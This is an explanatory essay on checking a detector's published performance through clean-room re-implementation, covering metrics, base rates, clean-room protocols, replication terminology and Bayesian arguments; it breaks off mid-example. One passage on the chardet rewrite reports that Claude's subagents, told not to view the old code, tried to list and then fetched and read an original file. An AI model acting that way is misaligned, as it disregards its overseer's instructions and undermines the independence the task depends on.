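# Independent Clean-Room Re-implementation as Evidence for a Detector's Reported Performance

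## What a detector's reported performance claims

A detector is a procedure that gives each item a score and flags the item when the score passes a threshold. Examples include malware scanners, blood tests for disease, programs that pick out computer-generated images, and classifiers for deception. A detector's developers usually publish a figure for how well it separates items that have some property (the positives) from items that lack it (the negatives) on a named dataset, and this figure is the detector's reported performance.

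Independent clean-room re-implementation is one way to check a detector's reported performance. Someone without access to the original code writes the detector again from its published description, runs the new version, usually on the same data, and compares the result with the reported figure. The two match if they agree within a tolerance the checker set beforehand. How useful a match is as evidence depends on what the figure was used to claim, and a single percentage can be used to make several different claims.

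### From an item to a number

To run an Android app through a malware detector, researchers first need the app's file, which they often get from a large archive. AndroZoo, a common source for Android studies, held more than 11 million apps from 18 sources when *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) drew on it.

The app then needs a label, malicious or benign, which can't be read directly from the file. In their own experiment, Arp and colleagues used an app as malware only if at least ten virus scanners had detected it. This rule is sensible, but it makes the dataset's ground truth the output of other detectors, and the services that pool scanner verdicts are not always consistent.

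*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) splits the data into three sets, each with one purpose. Training data are used to fit the detector's parameters. Validation data guide other choices, such as when to stop training and where to set the threshold. Test data are not used until the whole procedure is fixed. Leakage occurs when test items influence any earlier step, giving the detector information it would lack in real use.

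A program then turns the app into features, a list of numbers or yes/no entries such as whether the code contains a particular web address. In a simple detector, the score is a weighted sum of those features, and training finds weights that give malicious training apps high sums and benign ones low sums.

The threshold turns the score into a decision. Medical tests use thresholds in the same way. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) gives the example of serum bilirubin, where a test flags a patient as likely to have liver dysfunction if the concentration in the blood exceeds a certain level. Lowering this threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms among healthy ones. Finally, the researchers compare the decisions on the test set with the labels, count the four possible outcomes, and compute a metric from the counts.

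### The metrics, with a running example

Suppose the test set holds 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and the detector flags 900 of the positives and 10 of the negatives.

The true-positive rate is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 90%. Medical writers call it sensitivity and machine-learning writers often call it recall. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that the detector flags, here 1%. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 99%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 900 out of 910, or 98.9%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here 94.5%. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of positives among all the items, here 50%, a figure set by whoever assembled the test set.

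All of these except the base rate depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every positive scores higher than every negative.

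The running example fixes only one point on this curve. A curve that passes through a 1% false-positive rate and a 90% true-positive rate can have an AUC anywhere from 0.891 to 0.999, so two programs could agree exactly on the 900 and the 10 and still rank the items quite differently. Agreement on AUC, in turn, doesn't guarantee the same decisions at a given threshold. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing them doesn't change it. If scores run between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, and a new hospital's equipment halves every score, the AUC stays the same but the detector flags nobody.

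### How firm the two rates are

With only ten false alarms in 1,000 negatives, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the underlying false-alarm rate runs from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The true-positive rate is estimated more precisely relative to its size, with an interval of about 88% to 92%. So even if nobody has made a mistake, the reported "1%" is compatible with detectors whose false-alarm rates differ almost fourfold.

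Even that interval assumes that the 1,000 negatives are independent of one another. Often they are not: several apps come from one developer, or several scans from one patient. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for the loss,

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the average number of items per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. If the negatives came in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.6, the 1,000 items would carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. The correlation is rarely known with any precision, so the formula works better as a warning than as a correction.

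### What the base rate does to a flag

A user of the detector mostly wants to know whether to believe a flag, and for that the two rates are not enough. With base rate $\pi$, true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Now suppose the same detector, with the same threshold and the same two rates, processes a million items, of which 1 in 1,000 is positive.

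| | Test set (1,000 positives, 1,000 negatives) | In use (1,000 positives, 999,000 negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Positives missed | 100 | 100 |
| Negatives flagged | 10 | 9,990 |
| Negatives passed | 990 | 989,010 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct, even though accuracy rises. Accuracy is misleading when positives are rare, because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%. Precision in use is also subject to the sampling uncertainty in the false-positive rate. It is about 15% if the true rate is at the low end of its interval and about 5% if it is at the high end.

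Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a harsher case, a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of them from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-positive rate as low as about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With its 1% false-positive rate, the running example's detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day there and 18 genuine ones.

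AUC does not reflect how precision changes with the proportion of positives. Baygin and colleagues constructed two groups with the same score distributions within each class, but with 50% positives in one group and 5% in the other. The AUC is 0.934 in both, while precision at the same threshold drops from 94.4% to 47.2%.

### Three claims in one figure

Someone who calls the reported performance "correct" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

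The **computation claim** is that the described method, applied to the stated data, yields the reported number. In the running example, the claim is that the method flags 900 and 10 of these particular 2,000 items. It concerns the data files, the description, the program and the arithmetic, including the metric software, since packages can give different results. It could be true even if the labels were assigned at random.

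The **measurement claim** is that the reported number measures how well the detector detects malware on the kind of cases sampled. For this to be true, the labels must mark actual malware, the detector's score must respond to maliciousness rather than to something that merely accompanies it in this dataset, and the test items must be a fair and sufficiently large sample that wasn't used to build the detector.

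The **transfer claim** is that similar performance will hold on other data or in use, with next year's malware or another hospital's patients.

The last two claims have close counterparts in the philosophy of science. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats a benchmark score as a measurement that supports further conclusions only together with stated assumptions. Generalization is a conclusion about the expected error on new items from the same source. It needs test data that are independent of the model, drawn in the same way, and numerous enough. Conceptualization is a conclusion about the task the benchmark represents, and it depends largely on argument about whether the classes, labels and metric capture that task. The measurement claim covers both. Extrapolation is a conclusion about other datasets and related problems. It corresponds to the transfer claim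 and depends mainly on testing the model elsewhere. Freiesleben and Zezulka concede that one can often treat conceptualization and extrapolation as a single step. The two steps are worth separating when checking a detector, because a new dataset with the same labelling mistake would seem to confirm transfer without revealing the mistake.

Their analysis takes the score as given. The computation claim concerns the earlier step of obtaining that score, and it can be true even if the measurement and transfer claims are both false.

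Suppose, for example, that all 1,000 benign apps in the running example came from Google Play and most of the malicious ones came from other app stores. Apps from Google Play tend to carry some trace of the store, such as its web address. Suppose also that the trained detector flags every app without this trace and no others, and that 900 of the malicious apps and 10 of the benign ones happen to lack it. Anyone who follows the description on the same files will get exactly 900 and 10, so the computation claim is true. The measurement claim is false, because the 90% is the share of this malware that lacks the trace. If Google ran the detector on its own store, malicious apps there would carry the trace about as often as benign ones, so the detector would flag about 1% of each. It would catch about 10 in 1,000 malicious apps, rather than the 900 implied by the published figure. At a base rate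 of 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to 0.1%, the same as flagging apps at random.

That case is deliberately extreme, but a milder version occurs in real data. Arp and colleagues trained two published kinds of Android malware classifier on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, then repeated the exercise with malware from Google Play only. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% with the features from a system called DREBIN, and from 88.3% to 73.4% with the other set. The accuracy of the DREBIN version barely moved, from 99.4% to 98.0%. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards "benign". The classifiers kept most of their ability to find malware, so the higher figures were inflated but not meaningless. The same researchers had been able to reproduce the published approaches they examined, and credited the original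 work for this, so the approaches were reproducible even though the sample was bad.

Problems of this kind are common, at least in computer security. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and found sampling bias at least partly present in 90% of them, and lab-only evaluation in more than half. They picked the papers as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages are rough. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still tells researchers to read the review's list of pitfalls before designing an experiment.

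The measurement claim can also hold where the transfer claim fails. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test of image classifiers. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a study that rebuilt its test set by following the original collection procedure. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, which the study's researchers attributed more to subtle differences in how the two sets were collected than to years of tuning against the old one. The models kept the same ranking, so the modest transfer claim that one model would still beat another held, but claims about absolute performance, the kind usually reported for a detector, did not.

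The other two claims can be true even if the computation claim is false. Suppose the original program cleans the data in a way that the published description leaves out. The method as described might catch only 80% of the positives, so the published 90% would be wrong for that method, even though the program still catches 90% in daily use.

A check can therefore be judged adequate or inadequate only for a specific claim. Rerunning the original code on the original data makes the same result more likely, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) observes, but errors or biases in the code or data may still make that result wrong. Relabelling a sample of the test items helps test the measurement claim, and a trial on newly collected cases helps test the transfer claim. A re-implementation that uses the original data and labels mainly checks the computation claim.

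## What makes a re-implementation independent and clean-room

A re-implementation checks the computation claim only to the extent that the new program is written from the published description and not from the original code. The usual way to keep the new program independent of the original code is the clean room, a method computer makers used in the 1980s for legal reasons.

### Cloning the IBM PC

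In the early 1980s, several companies that wanted to sell machines able to run the IBM PC's software needed their own version of its BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer and operates its basic hardware. IBM sued firms such as Corona Data Systems and Eagle Computer for copying its BIOS, and they had to rewrite theirs. Phoenix Technologies, which began licensing a BIOS to clone makers in 1984, split the work between two teams. One team studied IBM's program, about 8 kilobytes of code, and wrote down everything it did without quoting any of it. A second team that had never seen the program then wrote a new BIOS from that specification. In such projects, a lawyer typically checks the specification for copyrighted material before the second team gets it.

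The clean-room procedure was meant to show that nobody had copied IBM's code, since independent creation is a defence against a copyright claim. The cloners wanted a BIOS that behaved like IBM's, not evidence that IBM's program was correct, so a good specification would have included any quirk of the original that existing software relied on.

Phoenix's first team got its specification by reading the code, so the original clean-room method needs one change before it can test a detector. If a checker wrote the specification from a detector's code, it would include any step that the program performs but the paper leaves out. A match would then confirm the program rather than the published method. The specification has to be the authors' own description, plus anything they add on the record.

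### A protocol for a detector

A clean-room check needs at least two people: a coordinator, who may see the full paper, and a programmer, who sees only what the coordinator passes on.

1. Fix the specification. The coordinator gathers the paper, its appendices and the documentation of the data, takes out the results, and gives the programmer a dated copy. Anything the programmer needs later goes in as a dated amendment.
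2. Log every question to the authors, with the answer. Questions go through the coordinator, because a helpful reply may contain a piece of the original code.
3. Hide the reported number, since a programmer who knows the target can keep adjusting an unclear step until the result agrees. The number often appears in the abstract, in figures and in later papers, so this takes some care.
4. Fix the tolerance. For the running example, the coordinator might accept 890 to 910 flagged positives and 7 to 13 flagged negatives.
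5. Freeze the code. The programmer debugs on the training and validation data and hands over a final version, and only then does the coordinator run it on the test set. If training involves random choices, the two agree on the number of runs beforehand.
6. Compare the results, and publish the comparison whichever way it comes out.
7. Disclose all access to original material, including accidental access.

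The log of questions matters because the original authors' answers can affect whether a re-implementation succeeds. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers and chose not to contact the authors, because the documentation should contain all the necessary information. They cite an earlier attempt to re-implement 255 papers, in which the success rate rose from 63.5% to 84% after contact with the authors. If answers can make that much difference, they are part of the specification, and readers need to see them.

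The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, gives only a general rule for how closely results must agree. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) requires agreement to within what is acceptable for experiments of the given type, and the differences should not change the paper's main claims. Here, the relevant variation comes from random choices in training, software versions and ambiguities in the description. The 95% interval for the true-positive rate would be the wrong tolerance because it allows for different samples of malware, whereas both programs process the same 1,000 positives. Even on the same samples, the variation can be large. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, cite work in which non-deterministic software libraries alone caused differences of 10%. Repeated training runs,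 scored on the validation data, give some idea of the size of this variation before anyone opens the test set.

*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) would make parts of this protocol official by having journals and conference proceedings award badges when outsiders confirm a published result. The outsiders would report which claims they checked, how the old and new results compare, and details such as the hardware, the handling of random seeds and the acceptable statistical tolerance. They would also have to disclose any access to the original implementation and attest that they worked independently of it, and journals would treat a deliberate falsehood as a research integrity issue. A badge would therefore be decent evidence that the checkers did not copy the original code. It would be weaker evidence that they did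 not steer towards the published figure, because the proposal does not require anyone to hide that figure or freeze the new code.

### Degrees of independence

Clean-room rules cover code, but a detector's result also depends on materials that checkers commonly take from the authors: the dataset, the labels, the training and test split, the preprocessed features, and sometimes the weights learned in training. Both sides may also use the same metric library.

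The checker often has little choice. Gundersen and colleagues found four cases where the article did not describe how the authors split the data, and four where the authors had not shared their preprocessed dataset. In five cases, the dataset available online did not match the one in the article. If a paper mentions only a random 80/20 split, nobody can recover the same test items without the authors' list.

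Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and a checker can state it by listing what was new and what was not.

| What the checker writes | What the checker takes from the authors | What the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | Everything | Whether the authors' code and data produce the number |
| Scoring code | Trained weights, features, split, labels, data | The steps from features to flags |
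| Training and scoring code | Features, split, labels, data | Training as well |
| Everything from raw file to metric | Split, labels, data | The whole described method |
| Everything, with a new split | Labels, data | The whole method, and whether the number depends on one particular split |

Anything the original program and the re-implementation share can introduce the same mistake into both. Reusing the weights reduces independence the most, because a checker who loads them into a new scoring program will probably get 900 and 10 even if the paper misdescribes the detector's training. Reusing the metric code reduces it the least, because a checker can recompute the rates from the four counts by hand and an AUC from the scores in a few lines of code.

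When Gundersen and colleagues had to write code themselves, they used the original study's programming language and, where they could, the same library versions. This removes some uninteresting reasons for the results to differ, but it also makes the new program less independent.

Translating the original code into another programming language is much closer to rerunning it than to re-implementing it. Every line is new, but the translator follows the original code step by step and so reproduces its departures from the paper. Raff and Farris give the example of word2vec, an influential method for representing words as lists of numbers. Many researchers studied how it worked, but through the released code or direct translations of it, and six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the paper and the code perform different steps. López-Moreno and colleagues also consider a change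 of language insufficient unless the checkers wrote the new code from the paper without access to the original code.

A study on new data tests a different claim, that the detector's performance transfers to other data. If both the code and the data are new and the result differs, either could be the cause. Testing the re-implementation on the original data first, and then on other data, usually makes the cause clearer.

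### Reproduction and replication

Most writers call these checks "reproduction" and "replication", but they disagree about which is which. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout, an early advocate of such checks in computational work, used "reproduction" for running the same software on the same inputs and "replication" for writing new code from a published description. According to *Replicability or reproducibility?*, many later authors swapped the meanings of the two words after an influential paper by Chris Drummond.

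ACM has used both conventions. Under version 1.0 of its rules, "Results Replicated" meant that other people had obtained the main results using at least some materials from the authors, and "Results Reproduced" meant that they had done so without those materials. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that the two terms would swap meanings, to bring computing into line with other fields. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 follow the old definitions, and later badges follow the new ones. ACM did not update documents that already had badges, so "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2019 means nearly the opposite of what it means on a paper from 2021. On the archived page for version 1.0, the list of terms confusingly puts the new definitions under headings from the old scheme, and only the badge descriptions further down keep the old definitions.

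Another difficulty with ACM's definitions is that they depend on whether the checkers used the authors' "artifacts", which include input datasets as well as software. Under a strict reading, a clean-room re-implementation that uses a dataset the authors built still uses their artifacts. López-Moreno and colleagues keep ACM's current terms but base the distinction on code, which suits detectors better. In their scheme, a reproduction uses at least some of the authors' code, and a replication obtains the results through an independently developed implementation.

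The 2019 US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results using the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. A re-implementation tested on the original data fits neither definition because it uses new code with the same data.

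Odd Erik Gundersen, the lead author of the study of 22 papers, avoids the problem by classifying checks by what the checker works from. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), R1 means the text alone, R2 text and code, R3 text and data, and R4 all three. A clean-room check of a detector on its original data is R3. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* describes a trade-off in which R4 gives stronger reproducibility and R1 stronger generalizability. Gundersen also grades the result. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the new outcome is the same as the old one, analysis reproducible if the outcome differs but the same analysis leads to the same interpretation, and interpretation reproducible if the analysis also differs but the conclusion holds. If a detector reported to catch 90% catches 87% when re-implemented, the result might count as analysis reproducible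 but fail a one-point tolerance.

The difference between R3 and R4 was large. Gundersen and colleagues fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers that came with code and data, but only five of the 15 that came with data alone. Of the other ten, five failed and five gave no result to compare. The team allowed at most 40 hours per paper, so the low rate partly reflects how hard it is to rebuild a method from text and does not mean that two thirds of the papers were wrong.

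| Source | Rerun of the authors' code and data | New code, authors' data | New code, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, to 14 May 2020 | Replicated | Depends on whether the data count as an artifact | Reproduced |
| ACM, from 15 May 2020 | Reproduced | Depends on whether the data count as an artifact | Replicated |
| National Academies, 2019 | Reproducibility | No term | Replicability |
| *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* | R4 | R3 | R1 |
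| Raff and Farris | Replication | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
| López-Moreno and colleagues | Reproduction | Replication | Not addressed |

Anyone reporting a check would do better to state who wrote the code, from what, and on which data.

### Coding agents and their training data

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, have made re-implementation much easier. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, noted in March 2026 that they can do a version of clean-room work in hours. López-Moreno and colleagues don't count it as a replication if someone gives an agent the original repository and asks it to rewrite or translate the code. They have no rule for an agent that receives only the paper but runs on a model that may have been trained on the repository. Attestation doesn't help much in that case, because people can say whether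 they opened the repository themselves, but users of a commercial model usually can't find out what its training data contained.

Such exposure could produce a false match. If the original code includes a data-cleaning step that the paper leaves out, a model that had absorbed that code might add the step unnoticed, and the checker would wrongly credit the match to the published description. The model may also have absorbed the reported number, so deleting it from the specification might not hide it from the model.

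The best-documented case involves chardet, a widely used Python library that detects a text file's character encoding. In 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had Anthropic's Claude rewrite it so that he could release it under a different licence, rather than to match a published figure. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that this was no clean room, since the people responsible had ample exposure to the old code. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard concedes that the process only approximated one. When he asked Claude to describe the old program from memory, with no access to files or the web, it gave a detailed account of the design, including how the program breaks ties between plausible encodings. It also omitted several components, got one confidence formula wrong, and invented names for things that have none in the code. The model's memory was unreliable, but it went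 well beyond general familiarity and could easily include a step missing from a paper.

Blanchard had also told Claude not to look at the existing code. On the first day, one of its subagents (helper processes it starts for smaller tasks) tried to list the old files anyway, and he refused permission. Two days later, subagents fetched and read a 567-line file from the old version through a connection to the code-hosting site GitHub. By then the detection engine was finished, and that session was about compatibility with the old interface. Blanchard himself had pointed Claude to some other old files, mostly his own work. Because an agent may not follow instructions, a clean-room check needs an environment from which the agent can't reach the original, and a log of everything it opens.

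In his defence, Blanchard points out that a plagiarism checker found an average similarity of 0.04% between the new version and the previous one. That is good evidence against wholesale copying of text, but much weaker evidence of the independence needed to check a result. Corbet (2026) observes in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation into another language, such as Lisp, would also score low, yet most people would agree that it derived from the original. Similarity is not conclusive evidence of copying either. In the copyright case *NEC v. Intel*, a contractor who had seen only specifications wrote code that partly resembled Intel's, and the judge attributed this to the constraints of the task.

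The risk is lowest when there was no code for the model to learn from. In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) used an agent to redo the analysis of a study of writing style whose authors had released their data in April 2026 but not their analysis code. The agent's version matched the main correlation, 0.244, to three decimal places. All seven effects that the original researchers set out to test had the same direction as published but different sizes. In one case the agent found −1.17, compared with the published −0.56. Maier and colleagues attribute the larger discrepancies to an averaging step that the original paper did not fully specify. This is what one would expect from a program written from the description, since a copy of the original code would have used the same averaging.

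If the original code was public before the model's training ended, a checker can at least ask the model, offline, to recite what it can about the code, as Blanchard did. A stricter test would be to change a minor detail in the specification and see whether the agent's program follows the altered text or the original code. A model that passes both tests may still retain something relevant from training. A checker can therefore reasonably call an agent's work clean-room only if the original code was unavailable both in training and during the task. Otherwise, the checker should report that the agent worked in isolation and that its earlier exposure is unknown.

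## How much a matching result supports the claim

If a paper reports that a detector catches 90% of positives, and a checker's new program also catches 90%, most people will trust the figure more. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The two implementations are independent.
2. They give the same number.
3. If the number were wrong, it would be an unlikely coincidence for two independent implementations to give it.
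4. So the number is probably right.

The argument has to use "right" in the same sense throughout. Its premise about coincidence is much more plausible for the claim about computation than for the claim about measurement.

### The argument from coincidence

The best-known version of this argument comes from microscopy. *Microscopes*, a 1983 chapter by the philosopher Hacking, describes small dots called dense bodies that appear in red blood platelets under a low-powered electron microscope. The dots could have been parts of the cell or artifacts of the instrument. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts. He fixed slices of platelet to a metal grid with a letter in each square, took electron micrographs, and then examined the same squares with fluorescent staining and a different microscope. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes of looking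 at the pictures Skaer knew that they were not artifacts.

The two instruments depend on what Hacking calls "essentially unrelated chunks of physics", so it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same pattern of artifacts. He says this gives excellent but not conclusive reason to think the dots are real. The agreement doesn't show what the dots are, just as a match between two detectors doesn't show whether their scores respond to malware or to some trace of the app store.

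A detector and its re-implementation have much more in common than Skaer's two microscopes, because the two programs follow one description and usually process the same files with the same labels. A closer comparison would be two microscopes that different firms built from the same plans, both pointed at the same slice. If their pictures agree, a scratched lens is unlikely to have produced what they show, but a flaw in the plans or damage to the slice still could have. Such damage has misled biologists. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, mentions the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure that early electron micrographs showed in bacteria. It turned out to be an artifact of how people had prepared the samples.

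Whether agreement would be a coincidence depends on what might be wrong with the reported number. If the original programmer made a coding error, a second programmer would match the number only by making an equivalent error or by luck. If the labels or the sample are bad, the two results should agree anyway, as with the earlier detector that responds only to traces of Google Play.

### A worked calculation

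Bayes' theorem gives a rough estimate of how much a match supports the measurement claim. Suppose that before any check, someone gives the claim an 80% chance of being correct. The remaining 20% is split between a private error, which is present only in the original program, and a shared error, which would also appear in a re-implementation. After a match, the probability of each possibility is its prior probability times the chance of a match under that possibility, divided by the sum of these products across all three.

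| | Prior | Chance of a match | Product | After one match | After two matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.680 | 0.902 | 0.909 |
| Private error | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| Shared error | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.068 | 0.090 | 0.091 |

If the reported figure is correct, the chance of a match is 0.85 rather than 1, because the checker may introduce a bug or misread the paper. If the figure comes from a private error, the chance is low, because the new program would have to reach the same wrong number some other way. If it comes from a shared error, the chance is again 0.85, because the checker inherits the mistake from the data or the description.

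The first match nearly eliminates private error and raises the probability that the claim is correct by about ten percentage points. The second adds less than one. After $n$ matches, the probability is

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.85^n}{0.80 \times 0.85^n + 0.12 \times 0.05^n + 0.08 \times 0.85^n},$$

which approaches 0.80/0.88, or about 0.909. No number of further matches can take it higher. The claim was ten times as likely as a shared error at the start, and it stays ten times as likely because a match favours neither.

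A match is strong evidence for the computation claim, that the method yields the number, but more modest evidence that the number measures detection. Suppose that 0.07 of the 0.08 for shared error covers bad labels or a bad sample, which leave the computation claim true, and the other 0.01 covers a fault in a metric package that both programs use. The probability of the computation claim then starts at 0.87 and rises to 0.981 after one match, with a ceiling of 0.989.

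### Changing the assumptions

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for detectors in general. The calculation assumes that the three possibilities don't overlap, that each new checker works independently of the previous ones, and that checkers publish mismatches as readily as matches. The chance of 0.05 also assumes that separate programmers rarely make the same mistake, which is an empirical question.

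| Assumption changed | After one match | After two matches | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.902 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Shared error 0.02, private error 0.18 | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| Shared error 0.18, private error 0.02 | 0.815 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Chance of a match 0.50 if correct or shared error | 0.897 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Chance of a match 0.30 if private error | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.909 |
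| Chance of a match 0.85 if private error | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

How much a match supports the claim depends mostly on how the initial doubt is split between private and shared error. If nearly all the doubt concerns the labels or the sample, which both implementations share, a match adds almost no support for the measurement claim. A vague description makes matches rarer but has little effect on how much support a match provides, because it lowers the chance of a match both for correct figures and for figures with shared errors.

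The ceiling exists only if a match is exactly as likely under a shared error as under a correct figure. If the mistake is in an ambiguous sentence that a few programmers read differently, the chance of a match under a shared error might be 0.80 instead of 0.85. Repeated matches would then push the probability that the figure is correct towards 1, but reaching 99% would take 38 of them.

A match can also be more likely under a shared error than under a correct claim, because leakage often makes a detector's task easy, and results on an easy task are stable and simple to match. If the chance of a match under shared error is 0.95, the probability that the claim is correct rises to 0.892 after one match, then falls to 0.889 after the second and keeps falling with each further match. A long run of easy matches on a near-perfect score is therefore a reason to check the data for leakage.

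### Jurors who see the same evidence

Political theorists have studied the same ceiling in juries. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each juror is more likely than not to vote correctly, and that the votes are independent given the truth about the defendant. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the jury grows.

Dietrich and List (2004) object in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real jurors don't each get their own view of the crime. They all see the same evidence, which may be misleading, for example if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene. In the paper's model, votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. If an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty", the observer should conclude that the evidence is misleading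 and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. Adding jurors averages out mistakes in reading the evidence, so the majority converges on the best reading of it, and the probability that the majority is correct converges on the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

Earlier models had allowed for jurors who influence one another, but there the probability usually still went to 1, only more slowly. Shared evidence changes the limit itself. For a unanimous "guilty" vote in a very large jury, Dietrich and List derive

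$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{unanimous}) \to \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-r}{r} \cdot \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}},$$

where $r$ is the prior probability of guilt, $p_1$ is the chance that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and $1-p_0$ is the chance that it points to guilt if the defendant is innocent. If a court requires 95% certainty and this limit is lower, even a unanimous jury of ten million can't justify a conviction.

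The formula applies to the worked case if the jurors are the original programmer and the checkers, the evidence is the dataset, labels and description, and "guilty" means "the measurement claim is correct". Then $r$ is 0.80, and $p_1$ is 1 because the shared materials always support a correct figure in this simplified case. The chance that they support a wrong figure is the share of wrong figures that come from shared errors, 0.08/0.20, or 0.4. The limit is 1/(1 + 0.25 × 0.4), which is again 0.909.

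Getting past this limit requires new evidence, which can come from relabelling the items or collecting new ones. Another program working from the same files only provides another analysis of the same evidence.

### Whether varied evidence is always better

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found that the variety-of-evidence thesis can fail, so more independent checks are not always better. The thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly.

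In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable, with probability $r$, or a randomizer that gives a positive report with probability $a$ whatever the truth. Two positive reports from separate instruments are stronger evidence than two from the same instrument only if $2(1-a)(1-r) < 1$. When that condition fails, repeating the test on one instrument is better, because a randomizer with a small $a$ would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so getting two is evidence that the instrument works.

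Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replies that scientists mostly worry about systematic bias. If someone computes a correlation twice with the same software and data, the results will match whether or not the correlation supports the hypothesis. He replaces the randomizer with a biased source that always gives the same answer, so a second positive report from it adds nothing.

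The two models give very different answers for the same inputs. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a 50% probability, an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and $a$ is 0.2. In the simplified version of the model that Claveau uses, one positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to 69%, and a second from an independent instrument raises it to 84%. If the second report comes from the same instrument instead, the probability rises to 88% when unreliable instruments randomize but stays at 69% when they are systematically biased.

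Detectors can have both kinds of fault. If the published figure came from a lucky training run, rerunning the original program with new random seeds will probably reveal that, much as Bovens and Hartmann describe. If the labels are wrong, a rerun will use the same labels and repeat the error, like Claveau's repeated correlation.

A re-implementation on the original data falls between a repeat and a fully independent test. Claveau's example of an intermediate case is the OPERA experiment's 2011 report of neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. Another experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam from CERN but its own detector, so it could reveal a defect in OPERA's equipment, which is now the accepted explanation, but not every fault in the beam. Claveau modelled such cases and found that more independence usually gives more support. The exceptions occur only when initial trust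 in each source is below about 18%, which would be unusually low for a published detector.

*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in both models an unreliable instrument gives completely irrelevant information. In its own model, the instruments' faults are milder. Reliable instruments make random errors, and the others have a bias that is not perfectly consistent. This model fits most software better, because a program with a small bug may still give a nearly correct figure.

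Schupbach's account is the most useful one for planning a check. He argues that varied tests help because each can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not, rather than because the tests are independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jostling in water. He tried pollen from other plants, which ruled out the peculiar shape of the first grains as the cause, and then ground-up minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments had nearly everything in common and could have failed for many of the same reasons, but each was still valuable for the explanation it could eliminate.

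On this view, a re-implementation that reuses the original's data, labels and description can still be a good test, as long as it differs in the respect that is in doubt. A first re-implementation can rule out a coding error as the explanation for the reported figure. A second one in another programming language rules out little more, so the effort is probably better spent on having someone relabel 200 test items.

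### What counts as a match

The calculations so far treat a match as a yes or no, but a match supports the claim more when it is harder to get. Suppose the numbers of positives flagged by two correct versions of the running example's detector differ randomly, with a standard deviation of six. Suppose also that if the published 900 is a private error, a sound re-implementation is equally likely to flag any number from 800 to 950.

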